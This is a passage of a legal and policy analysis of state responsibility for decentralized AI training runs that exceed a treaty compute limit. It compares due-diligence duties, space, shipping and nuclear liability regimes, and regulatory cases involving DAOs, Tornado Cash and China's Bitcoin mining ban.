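Even so, the reasoning about combined efforts seems to carry over well. It rests on the fact that several states can each do part of what is needed to prevent a genocide, and the same is true of stopping a training network. The International Court of Justice has also applied part of the 2007 ruling in its climate opinion, which quotes the duty to use all reasonably available means but replaces "genocide" with "harm".

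In the same opinion, the Court said that the customary duty to prevent environmental harm covers global processes to which everyone contributes, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct damage across a border. A risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and private parties, even if each state's share is hard to identify. States must therefore consider the cumulative effects of activities that might look insignificant on their own. On this reasoning, E could not defend itself by pointing out that its nodes supplied only 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

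There are important differences between emissions and compute, however:

- **The effect of each contribution.** The risks of climate change rise with every increment of warming. Under a compute limit, E's share is lawful unless the total passes 10^24 FLOP, so whether E has done anything wrong depends on what happens in other countries. This makes it more important to prove that E knew, or should have known, the size of the whole run.
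- **The evidence of danger.** The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because science had established the risk beyond dispute. There is no comparable consensus about the level at which training compute becomes dangerous. The parties' decision to set a limit would have to take the place of that evidence.
- **The measurement of shares.** States already report their emissions under the UN climate convention, and the Court considered it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution. Nobody keeps national accounts of the compute supplied to open networks, though chips and hours would be easy to count if the records existed.
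- **The source of the duty.** States must protect the climate under customary law as well as under treaties. No similar custom appears to exist for AI training, so a country outside the agreement could probably host nodes without breaching anything.

An advisory opinion is also not binding, though courts and governments give it considerable weight. It is good authority for the narrow point that a state can't avoid a duty of care merely because its contribution is small, but it does not show that states have such a duty for compute.

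### Applying the conditions to the six states

Suppose all six states must make reasonable efforts to stop people and companies within their jurisdiction from taking part in an oversized run. No government has joined or directed the run, and all the nodes are data-center servers.

| State | What its government did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Received a list of seven servers from another party and did not respond | Breach |
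| B | Banned participation but never checked a data center | Probably a breach |
| C | Checked its data centers and disconnected the nodes it found, but missed one that the owner had disguised | No breach |
| D | Had few trained staff, asked other parties for help and found nothing | Probably no breach |
| E | Knew about two servers but left them running because others would replace them | Breach |
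| F | Knew about the operator's plan and did not order it to stop | Breach, if the duty covers companies that only direct training |

B passed a suitable law, but the Pulp Mills judgment also requires vigilance in enforcing it. B's best defense would be that it had no sign of any nodes on its territory. That would be more convincing if the nodes were gaming cards in private homes, since B could not search homes at will. Under the 2007 ruling, a state has to act only as far as international law allows, and its obligations to protect privacy would be among those limits.

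E's decision is harder to defend because compliance would have taken so little effort. If about 24 nodes were active, a tenth of the network would be two or three servers. E could have written to their owners or the data centers.

F hosts no nodes and no training, but it would probably be the easiest state to bring a claim against, because it has to find only one company, whose plans are public, and can regulate that company directly. The duty in the Pulp Mills case covered all activities under a state's jurisdiction and control, including those of private operators. That seems to include a company that writes the software and chooses the data from an office in F.

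F would have a weak defense if it argued that an order would have been useless because the network could have continued without the operator. That may be true of a run like Covenant-72B, but the 2007 ruling makes it largely irrelevant, because an order might at least have delayed the run while the participants looked for new leadership. For a run like Pluralis-8B, the argument would be wrong, because the company's own machines were necessary for training.

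The network's storage provider may bring in a seventh state. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, a US company, so the United States might have been able to interrupt the run without locating any of the GPUs. Whether such a state must act depends on the scope of its duty. The duty to prevent genocide applies to any state with the power to help restrain it, wherever it occurs. A compute agreement with an equally broad duty could cover the home states of storage companies, payment services and code-hosting sites.

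### A guarantee compared with reasonable efforts

If the states had instead guaranteed that nobody on their territory would contribute to an oversized run, neither C's careful inspection nor D's lack of staff would be a defense. A claimant would need to prove that the run had nodes in the state and exceeded the limit, but not what the government knew or could have done.

That helps enforcement when nodes are easy to move and governments can conceal what they know. But a government would have to control every capable chip in the country to be sure of keeping such a promise. Many governments would probably refuse to make that promise, or would agree only if the limit were high enough to exclude small contributors.

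The word "prevent" probably wouldn't create a guarantee. Argentina argued that it did in the Pulp Mills case and lost, and the International Court of Justice also read the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent as a duty of effort. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires states to "not permit" oversized runs. The 1941 Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada similarly held that no state may "permit" the use of its territory to cause serious damage by fumes in another. The Court traces today's duty of due diligence to that award, so a tribunal would probably interpret "not permit" as a duty of effort too, unless the rest of the agreement indicated otherwise.

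Whichever standard applies, a duty to prevent also has a gap, because under the 2007 ruling a state breaches it only if the event happens. If all six governments ignored the run and it collapsed at 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP, none would have breached a duty to prevent oversized runs. In the example, the breach would begin around day 145, although the governments should have acted earlier.

Separate duties to inspect data centers, share information and answer requests from other parties would close much of this gap. A state can breach these duties before the run reaches the limit, just as Uruguay breached its duty to cooperate without causing unlawful pollution. The duties could also be strict, because a government can always answer a request, even if it can't find every GPU.

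### Remedies once the weights are public

Another party could complain as soon as the run passed the limit, and it might not need to be a victim. The climate opinion confirms that when a treaty protects a common interest, any party may demand that another party stop breaching it, though only an injured state may claim reparation for itself. A treaty that limits compute to protect everyone from dangerous models would probably protect a common interest in this sense.

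While the run continues, the obvious remedy is cessation, which means the state must end its breach. A to E would have to find and disconnect nodes, and F would have to order the operator to stop providing updates, data and instructions.

A state's failure to prevent training ends when the training does, but the model still exists. Covenant AI, for example, released its model's final weights and earlier versions under an Apache License, which allows people to copy, change and share them. Unless the agreement also prohibited keeping or distributing an illegal model, it is unclear what continuing breach a court could order a state to end.

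Restitution would require restoring the situation before the breach. F could order the operator to delete its copies and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but neither step would affect copies people had already downloaded. The Court has acknowledged that restitution is often difficult or unfeasible for environmental damage, and it looks no easier here. Restitution might work if F acted before publication and the operator had the only complete copy, which is possible with a design like Pluralis's.

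A victim could claim compensation instead, but it would have to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the state's failure and the damage. The futility argument does not excuse a breach, but it can defeat a compensation claim. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Yugoslavia had done its duty. It therefore awarded no compensation for the failure to prevent the genocide and issued a declaration that Serbia had broken the Convention.

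Spare nodes would make compensation from a host state similarly hard to obtain. In the earlier example, an attack using the finished model causes $100 million of damage. If the court asked whether E's action alone would have prevented the run, E would owe nothing. If it divided the damage in proportion to compute, E would owe $10 million. Under the Guiding Principles on shared responsibility, E could owe the whole amount.

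The climate opinion leaves open which result is right. The Court rejected the argument that several simultaneous causes excuse a state from paying, but it declined to presume causation. It cited an earlier judgment in which it had accepted that responsibility for part of an injury may be allocated among several actors. That approach would favor the $10 million result, but only if the victim first proved a causal link to E's failure.

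Asking separately whether each host's failure caused the harm could leave the victim with no compensation, even though all five hosts together could have prevented the run. Each could argue that the run would have continued in the other four without it. The parties could avoid this by agreeing in advance to pay in proportion to the compute supplied from their territory, or to pay a fixed sum for each undiscovered server.

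F would find it harder to avoid paying if it could have stopped the whole run with one order. The victim would still have to prove that the attackers used this particular model and could not have done the same damage with a lawful one. That may be the hardest part of the claim when many similar models are available.

The most useful remedy in practice may be a guarantee of non-repetition. A court could, for example, require A to promise to answer future warnings and check its data centers. All six states would still have to enforce the limit, because a breach does not end the duty to do so. That duty would be urgent once the weights were public, because another network could start from the finished model. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a lower limit for further training, which a network as fast as Covenant AI's would reach in about two weeks.

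## How other treaties make states answer for private activity

The parties to a compute agreement can write their own rule on who is responsible for a private training run, instead of relying on the general law's demanding test of control and flexible duty of care. Under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" a special rule of international law governs the matter.

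The International Law Commission's commentary confirms that this includes attribution, since a treaty can define "the State" for its own purposes. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, covers only torture that an official commits, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in. The Commission considers this definition probably narrower than the general rules. A compute agreement that included "acquiescence" would still cover state E in the earlier example, whose government knew about two servers and left them running.

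A court will treat a treaty rule as replacing the general rule only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a sign that the parties meant one to exclude the other. Dealing with the same subject is not enough. A clause making each party responsible for any training run conducted from its territory, whoever conducts it, would meet that test.

The parties can also replace only some of the ordinary rules, so they could change attribution and keep the rules on reparation. Victims would still benefit, because if the training counted as state F's own act, they would have to prove that the model caused their loss, but not that a more careful government would have prevented the run.

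Treaties on spaceflight, shipping and nuclear power each pick out someone to answer for private activity, in very different ways.

### Space: a state answers for its companies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closest to treating private acts as a state's own. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities". Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs includes the text in its collection *International Space Law* (2025).

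On the usual reading, a state is responsible if its nationals broke the treaty in space, even without proof that the government directed them or was careless. The rule came from the Soviet Union, which had originally wanted to ban private spaceflight, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). The United States readily accepted it with a small change of wording.

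A minority of lawyers think that "national activities" means the state's own activities. For them, the general attribution rules still decide which private acts count as the state's, and a state only has to authorize and supervise the rest. In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Jack Wright Nelson expects both readings to produce similar results, because a state can't authorize what the treaty forbids it to do and should notice violations if it supervises properly.

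But if an operator deceived a careful supervisor, for example by secretly extending a licensed run past the limit, F would be responsible on the usual reading and probably not on the other. A compute agreement that borrowed the phrase "national activities" without defining it would raise the same dispute.

Article VI has remained in force as the industry has changed. Commercial providers now account for about 70 percent of launches, and in 2025 a rocket took off every 28 hours. But the treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state, so states can disagree about which of them that is when a company from one country launches from another.

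### Every launching state can be made to pay

The Liability Convention of 1972 deals with damage, and a victim doesn't need to show that anyone broke the law. It applies to every "launching State", which means:

- a state that launches a space object or procures its launch, and
- a state whose territory or facility someone uses for the launch.

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. It is liable for damage to another state's object in space only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. When several states launch together, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. The state that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. The launching states may agree on shares in advance, but this doesn't reduce what the victim can claim from each.

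The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, relying partly on the Convention, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Cosmos 954 was a government satellite with a single launching state, so the case is weak evidence of how the rules would work for a private project in several countries.

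Enforcement is also weaker than the term "absolute liability" suggests. If a year of diplomacy doesn't settle a claim, either side can demand a three-member claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise, they only have to consider it in good faith.

The Registration Convention of 1975 requires one state to register each space object. If an object has several launching states, they must "jointly determine which one of them" will register it, but the Convention has no tiebreaker if they can't agree. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the registering state keeps jurisdiction and control over the object. The other launching states remain liable for damage.

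This division of roles could suit a training network, where one government is often best placed to supervise the operator while several host the chips. Victims could bring claims against several states without all of those states trying to direct the training run.

### Ships: one flag and a duty of care

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention requires a ship to sail under one state's flag, which gives the ship its nationality, and generally subjects it to that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas (*Section 1. General Provisions*). The flag state must keep a register of its ships, exercise effective control over them and investigate if another state reports that it has failed to control them properly.

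A ship's flag identifies the state but doesn't make it responsible for everything that happens on board. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar, 2026) explains that private conduct is not attributable as such to the flag state, which is responsible only for its own lack of care. In a 2015 opinion on illegal fishing, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which Heidar now heads, held that a flag state must prohibit such fishing, have ways to enforce the ban and investigate reports about its vessels.

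The Convention also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but it does not define one. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, Guinea refused to recognize a ship's nationality because it saw no genuine link with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The Tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the requirement was meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively and that other states could not use it to challenge a registration. In *Virginia G* (2014), it confirmed that a genuine link is not a precondition for granting nationality.

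States can therefore register ships that have few ties to them. Open registries charge low fees and do not require a ship's real owner to live in the flag state or its crew to be local, according to *A Unified Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War* (2022). Cavalcanti de Mello Filho writes in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (2025) that such registries hold more than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage.

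Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers the Marshall Islands and Liberia responsible flag states, since a small country can supervise a foreign fleet through private inspectors, offices in major ports and the threat of deregistration. He is concerned about governments that don't want to supervise their ships. The "shadow fleet" of old tankers, many carrying sanctioned oil, has about 600 ships, or 17 percent of the world's tankers. When major registries expelled such ships, many moved to less established registries.

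In 2018 Gabon authorized a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run its ship registry, and by 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The European Union and the United Kingdom sanctioned the company in July 2025. States may run such registries even when they earn little from them. The Cook Islands expected only about 66,000 New Zealand dollars a year from its registry, which some 50 aging tankers trading with Russia joined in 2024.

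Like a shipowner, a run operator could choose the home state that suits it best. The operator could do so more easily, because a software company can reincorporate without moving any hardware.

### What happens to a ship without a flag

A warship may board a foreign vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. A ship that uses two flags for convenience can lose the protection of both.

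Navies have used this power repeatedly in 2026. In August, the European Union carried out its sixth recent inspection of a suspected shadow-fleet tanker (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*). American forces have also boarded ships in the Indian Ocean, including a sanctioned stateless tanker carrying Iranian oil (The Maritime Executive, *US Forces Board Sanctioned Stateless Tanker Carrying Iranian Oil*).

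Statelessness exposes a ship to inspection, but boarding the ship doesn't give it a flag state that can be held to its duties. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the EU boarded the tanker *Soufia1* and released it after confirming that it had no nationality.

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that when a ship's flag is valid but its flag state is plainly unwilling to control it, other states could refuse to respect that state's exclusive jurisdiction while leaving the registration intact. The *Saiga* judgment is an obstacle, though he argues that the Tribunal confused this step with a challenge to the registration. Heidar notes that the Tribunal has never had to decide what follows when a flag state is unable or unwilling to exercise control.

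### Nuclear power: one operator pays

The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (1963) directs victims to a company instead of a government. The operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident there without proof of fault. In general nobody else is liable, an arrangement lawyers call channelling, so a victim can't sue the firm that supplied a faulty valve.

The state where the plant stands designates or recognizes the operator, makes sure the operator has insurance, and pays if the insurance falls short, up to the limit on liability. The state therefore financially backs a named company without having to accept that the accident was its own act.

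Japan had joined no nuclear liability treaty when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, but its own law, like those treaties, makes a plant's operator solely liable. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected a claim against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, because only the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, could be liable. The law had required the company to hold 120 billion yen in insurance or other security. The company has since paid victims more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times that amount, with government financing.

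Channelling liability to the operator does little for foreign victims if the operator's state has not joined the liability treaty. The Soviet Union was not a party to the Vienna Convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries.

### The six states under each rule

The table applies the rules to the six-state example, in which A to E host the nodes and F is home to the run operator. It assumes that the node owners are nationals of their host states and that F registered the run and designated the operator.

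| Rule | Who answers | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | F for the operator; A to E for their node owners | A breach by their nationals, even if the government was careful |
| Launching state | A to E, each for the full damage; perhaps F | Damage, without proof of fault |
| Flag | F | F's own lack of care |
| Channelling | The operator, with F covering a shortfall | Damage, without proof of fault, up to a limit |

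In the earlier example of a $100 million attack, the launching-state rule would let the victim's government claim the full amount from E. If the five hosts had agreed to share costs by compute, A would owe $30 million and E would be left paying $10 million. The rule avoids the problem in the general law that each host can blame the other four.

F's position is less certain. The Liability Convention refers to "a State which launches or procures the launching", and in F a company did that. Lawyers disagree about whether a private launch makes the company's home state a launching state. If it doesn't, the rule would not cover the government that could most easily have found and regulated the operator. A compute agreement could avoid this by naming the operator's home state in the definition.

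The flag rule clearly identifies F as the relevant state, but F would not be liable if it had supervised the operator properly and the operator had deceived it. If nobody had registered the run, there would be no flag state.

Under channelling, the victim would sue the operator. If the operator had $20 million of insurance and the limit on liability was at least $100 million, F would pay any part of the remaining $80 million that the operator couldn't. A to E would pay nothing.

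That result depends on adapting the nuclear rule, which is based on the state where the plant stands. If each data center counted as a plant, every node owner would be an operator. The Vienna Convention makes operators jointly liable when the damage each one caused cannot reasonably be separated, and averaging makes that separation impossible. The agreement would instead have to attach liability to the training run and require F to designate the company directing the run as its operator.

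Article VI and the flag rule are better suited to enforcing the limit because they apply before anyone suffers damage, while the liability rules would matter only after an attack.

### Where a training run differs from a satellite, a ship or a reactor

A satellite's launching states never change, because the launch happens once, in known places. In the Pluralis-8B training run, a node joined or left about every 45 minutes on average. An agreement on decentralized training would have to specify whether a state becomes a "launching state" when the run starts or when a node on its territory joins.

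A rule that counted only the network's start would be easy to evade. An operator could begin with only its own nodes, as Pluralis did, keep them in one friendly country, and recruit the rest of the network later.

Counting every host would be harsh on small contributors. In a network as fast as Covenant AI's, one of 20 nodes does about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP in an hour, or roughly one part in 140,000 of the run in the example. A proportional share of the $100 million would be about $700, but under the launching-state rule the host could face a claim for the whole sum. A minimum contribution, below which a host owes nothing, would remove the worst cases, but operators could then spread nodes over more countries to keep each host below the minimum.

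Timing is another difficulty. If a state's nodes left on day 100 and the run passed the limit around day 145, the state contributed only while the run was still legal, but the finished model contains its nodes' work.

The flag rule works better when membership changes, because a ship keeps its nationality when its crew changes. A run could likewise keep one home state for as long as one operator directed it. The Law of the Sea Convention bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage except after a real transfer of ownership or a change of registry. A similar rule, without the exception for a change of registry, would stop an operator from reincorporating elsewhere on day 140 of a run. The rule would have to allow for cases like that of Covenant AI, which left Bittensor, after which other people planned the next run on Covenant AI's old subnet.

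But a ship carries its crew and equipment together, under a captain whom the flag state can regulate. The chips in a training run are in other countries, and F can't send inspectors into A's data centers. F could still order a company like Pluralis to exclude nodes, but it would have less power over a network that could replace its operator.

Navies may board stateless ships because the high seas belong to no state. That right does not carry over to training networks, since every node is on some state's territory. The agreement could instead require each party to disconnect any nodes on its territory that are taking part in an oversized run no state has registered. Unlike a stateless ship, for which no state is responsible, an unregistered run would then be the responsibility of every state hosting its nodes.

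The Convention's rule on pirate radio may be a closer match. The flag state, the broadcaster's home state, and any state that receives the signal or suffers interference can all prosecute illegal broadcasting from the high seas. A compute agreement could similarly allow prosecution by the operator's home state, the host states, and any state where people can download the model. That would let more governments prosecute, but it would not make any of them responsible for the run.

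Channelling works only if the operator exists for as long as the danger does. A nuclear plant has a license, a fixed address and assets that a court can reach, but a startup could dissolve after publishing its model and leave F to pay for the damage. Channelling would also protect node owners from claims, as it protects the suppliers of reactors. This protection is sensible if a government wants people to take part in a lawful industry, but it would weaken the owners' incentive to avoid an illegal run. The agreement could limit the protection to owners who joined a registered run in good faith.

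### Whether governments would accept such rules

The history of Article VI is mildly encouraging. The United States accepted responsibility for private spaceflight when there was very little of it, and the rule has survived the industry's growth. Open training networks are also small today, so governments might now accept a strict rule that they would reject once a large domestic industry opposed it.

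However, liability for a published model would be a much bigger commitment than liability for a satellite. A satellite usually falls once, and its launching states can estimate the damage, whereas people can copy a model without limit and misuse it for years. The Liability Convention reduces a state's liability if the claimant was grossly negligent or caused the damage on purpose, but it has no similar defense when unrelated criminals cause the damage. Few finance ministries would accept such liability for models without a cap on payments and a time limit on claims.

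In shipping, governments have resisted much milder demands. In 1956 the International Law Commission proposed making a genuine link between a ship and its flag state a condition for other states to recognize the ship's nationality. A 1958 conference removed that condition after El Salvador objected that it infringed state sovereignty. A 1986 UN convention was another attempt to strengthen the link, but it has never entered into force. Its preamble, as reproduced in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, calls for those who manage ships to be "readily identifiable and accountable".

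Governments would probably find it easiest to accept responsibility for operators incorporated in their own country, above a high threshold and with a cap on damages. They could license those companies and make them buy insurance, as they do with nuclear operators. Host states would be much less willing to accept joint liability for a network they don't control, and may agree to no more than a duty of reasonable care.

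Even a widely accepted treaty rule would not bind countries that never joined the treaty. An operator could incorporate in one of them, so the parties would still need to regulate the chips, storage and payments within their own jurisdiction.

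## What happened when governments regulated leaderless blockchain networks

If a run operator moves to a country outside the agreement, or gives up control of its network, the parties can act only on the people and companies they can still reach. Governments have already faced this problem with blockchain networks. Those cases concern trading, payments and Bitcoin mining, but they are the closest evidence of what happens when a regulator tries to regulate a system with no obvious owner.

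Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish two ways regulation can fail. In an "accountability gap", the authorities can't identify anyone to give an order to. In an "incapacitation gap", they can identify someone, but that person can no longer change the running system. Hu and Rong argue that either gap is enough to defeat ordinary regulation, and extend the argument to AI training.

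### Ooki DAO: a group of token holders as a defendant

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions about shared software, usually by voting with tokens. Ooki DAO controlled an Ethereum-based trading platform where anyone could use borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices.

An ordinary company, bZeroX, created the platform and held administrator keys that let it update the code, pause trading and direct the funds in the contracts. In August 2021 it transferred control to the DAO. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, alleged that the founders expected this to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. The platform continued to offer trading as before, without registering or checking customers' identities.

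In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the CFTC sued the DAO itself, so Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether a DAO can be liable at all. The law covered "any person", which includes associations, and he concluded that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. Industry groups argued that the token holders' voting rights did not amount to operating the platform, but Orrick disagreed because the holders controlled the keys.

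He also needed a link to the United States, and he found several. The platform was open to American users, token holders had voted while in the country, and a founder had advertised the platform from there.

Orrick ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He permanently barred further violations and ordered the website removed, which he reasoned might be the only way to make the ban effective. The order also covered companies that provided web hosting or domain names, according to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2023).

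The court could shut down the platform's website with the help of ordinary businesses such as web hosts. It could not remove the contracts this way, because no web host can delete code from Ethereum, and a skilled user can call a contract without a website. The token holders could have voted to pause trading, but the judgment did not name any of them. The founders had settled with the CFTC separately in 2022.

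The judgment is weak precedent because nobody defended the case and Orrick therefore took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who appeared for the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. Members of a training network would have the same reason to stay silent. A government would then win a judgment more easily but have more trouble finding someone to carry it out.

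### Lido DAO: which token holders are partners

Investors did appear in a later case about Lido DAO. Ethereum pays people who deposit its currency, ether, and help confirm transactions. Lido pools customers' ether for this purpose and keeps 5 percent of the rewards. Holders of its LDO tokens vote on who confirms the transactions.

Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 LDO tokens he bought in 2023 and alleged that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian island territory, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown, so Samuels sued Lido DAO and four investment firms that had bought its tokens. The court let him notify the DAO by posting on its own forum, where the *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* is still posted.

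The company Dolphin CL asked the court to dismiss the claim against Lido, arguing that Lido was only software that ran without human management. Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument in *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al*. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees. Chhabria also distinguished the code, which anyone could copy, from the group Samuels was suing, which ran this copy as a business.

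Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts. Lido's investors objected that a new partner usually needs the existing partners' consent, whereas anyone can buy an LDO token. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that the founders had apparently done so when they designed the tokens.

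He did not treat every token holder as a partner. Samuels's theory covered only those who could meaningfully take part in running the business, and Chhabria applied it to each firm:

| Firm | Alleged role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total; guided Lido's development | Stayed in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens; announced that it would take part in governance | Stayed in the case |
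| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens, then voted to sell itself more | Stayed in the case |
| Robot Ventures | Bought an unknown number of tokens; no sign of a role in governance | Dismissed |

These are allegations, which Chhabria had to assume were true at that stage. The case was still in progress in September 2025, when the court ruled that any right to move it to private arbitration had lapsed, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). In 2023, another California judge had let a similar partnership claim proceed against bZx DAO, Ooki's earlier name, according to Cal Corporate Law's *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?*

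On a training network like Covenant-72B's, this reasoning would apply to the run operator and to large token holders who act as validators. A person who only bought tokens would resemble Robot Ventures. Node owners are harder to classify. They earned money from the run but had no say in the data or settings, so they look more like contractors than co-owners. There is no record that contributors to Pluralis-8B were paid, so it would be hard to show that they were in business for profit.

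Partnership law could thus let a government reach the people who steer a training run, but probably not most of the people who own the chips. It might also encourage networks to become easier to find. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a commentary on the ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that token buyers could face almost unlimited liability and recommends forming a corporation or similar entity. A network that did so would have a legal name and a home state. California legislators considered a special legal form for decentralized nonprofit groups, but Cal Corporate Law reports that the bill died.

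### Tornado Cash: code that nobody can change

Ooki's token holders could still alter their platform, but the developers of Tornado Cash gave up that power over its main contracts in 2020. Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so observers can't easily match deposits to withdrawals.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Within days, the code-hosting site GitHub took down the project's code, and Circle, which issues a dollar-backed token, froze tokens held at the sanctioned addresses. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply and later partly recovered. Its smart contracts continued to accept deposits and pay out withdrawals throughout.

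In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. The sanctions law allowed the government to block "property", and the court held that the contracts were not property because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

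The ruling interprets only one American statute, and it leaves governments free to regulate the people and companies involved with such a contract. Its reasoning also doesn't cover contracts that someone can still change.

Prosecutors pursued the developers separately. Hu and Rong point out that the contracts kept running even after one developer, Alexey Pertsev, was sentenced to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but deadlocked on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors can usually retry deadlocked charges, so the verdict did not necessarily end the case.

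Tornado Cash is the best example of an incapacitation gap, because sentencing the developers could not give them back the power they had given up. But the early fall in use suggests that a government can reduce a system's reach even if it cannot shut the system down.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining resembles AI training more closely than the other cases do, because it requires specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Miners compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner adds the next entries to the blockchain and receives new coins. China had more miners than any other country when its government announced a crackdown in May 2021. Provinces shut down mines over the following weeks, and in September the authorities declared a nationwide ban.

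The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge, estimated how much of the world's mining took place in each country:

| Month | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% |

China's share of the world's mining capacity had already jumped to 22 percent in September 2021, the month of the formal ban. Miners could hardly have built that much capacity in a few weeks, so many had probably stayed in China and made their machines appear to be abroad until they felt safer.

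This was possible because of how Cambridge estimated miners' locations. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their members' work and divide the rewards. Several pools gave the researchers their members' approximate locations, based on internet addresses, and the researchers assumed that other miners were distributed the same way. But a miner who connects through a foreign relay appears in the wrong country. The participating pools also covered less than half of all mining, and their members may not have been typical.

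China's government could close large Bitcoin mines, which are easy to notice because they may draw tens of megawatts, but it couldn't stop the network. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021 but recovered by around the end of the year, as miners moved machines abroad and others expanded. Bitcoin's puzzles also get easier when miners leave, so transactions soon returned to their normal pace.

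### Two rules for deciding who is responsible

Regulators have also tried to define in advance who is responsible for a decentralized service. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, advised in 2021 that people with "control or sufficient influence" over such a service may count as its provider, whatever the service is called. Signs of control or influence include earning money from the service and being able to change its settings.

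Governments have found this test easier to adopt than to use. In the Task Force's surveys, many report that their rules cover decentralized finance, but few have licensed such a provider or taken action against one. A government can require anyone it identifies under the test to register and check customers, but a service with no such person continues to operate as before.

The European Union's 2023 regulation on crypto markets covers services that are only partly decentralized but excludes those that operate "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". The regulation does not define "fully", so national authorities must decide case by case. They can supervise exchanges and companies that hold customers' assets, but a service that qualifies for the exclusion can continue to operate without a license.

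The influence test seems a much better model for a compute limit. Covenant AI changed settings for every node during its run, which looks like sufficient influence even though it owned few or none of the chips. Pluralis had even more control. Neither run would qualify as fully decentralized today, but an exclusion for fully decentralized runs would give operators a reason to give up control on paper. An operator could manage a run for 144 days and transfer it to token holders the day before it passed the limit, much as bZeroX transferred its platform to a DAO.

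### Why training is easier to interrupt

The table compares what the authorities or plaintiffs reached in each case with the closest equivalent in AI training.

| Case | Within reach | Beyond direct reach | Closest equivalent in AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki DAO | Founders, website, web hosts | Contracts on Ethereum | A run operator and its website |
| Lido DAO | Large investors, as alleged partners | Founders abroad | Large token holders who act as validators |
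| Tornado Cash | Developers, code host, token issuer | Unchangeable contracts | A finished model that anyone can download |
| China's ban | Large mines in China | Hidden mines and mines abroad | Nodes in one host state |

In their paper on sovereign agents, Hu and Rong define "infrastructural hardness" as the degree to which a system resists intervention or collapse. A training run has considerably less of it than Tornado Cash.

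**A training run needs continual work.** It makes progress only while people supply chips to that particular run, and in every round somebody must select, store and distribute the updates. By contrast, the computers that maintain Ethereum will execute a Tornado Cash withdrawal as part of their normal operation, even if no developer has touched the code for years.

If a B200 chip rents for $4 an hour, a price assumed for illustration, 160 chips cost $15,360 a day, or about $4.4 million over the 289 days of the example. This money would go towards renting or buying servers, and most of it would pass through cloud companies, chip dealers and token exchanges, all of which governments can regulate.

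Bitcoin's puzzles become easier when miners leave, but a training run still requires the same amount of computation when nodes leave, so it takes longer unless others replace them.

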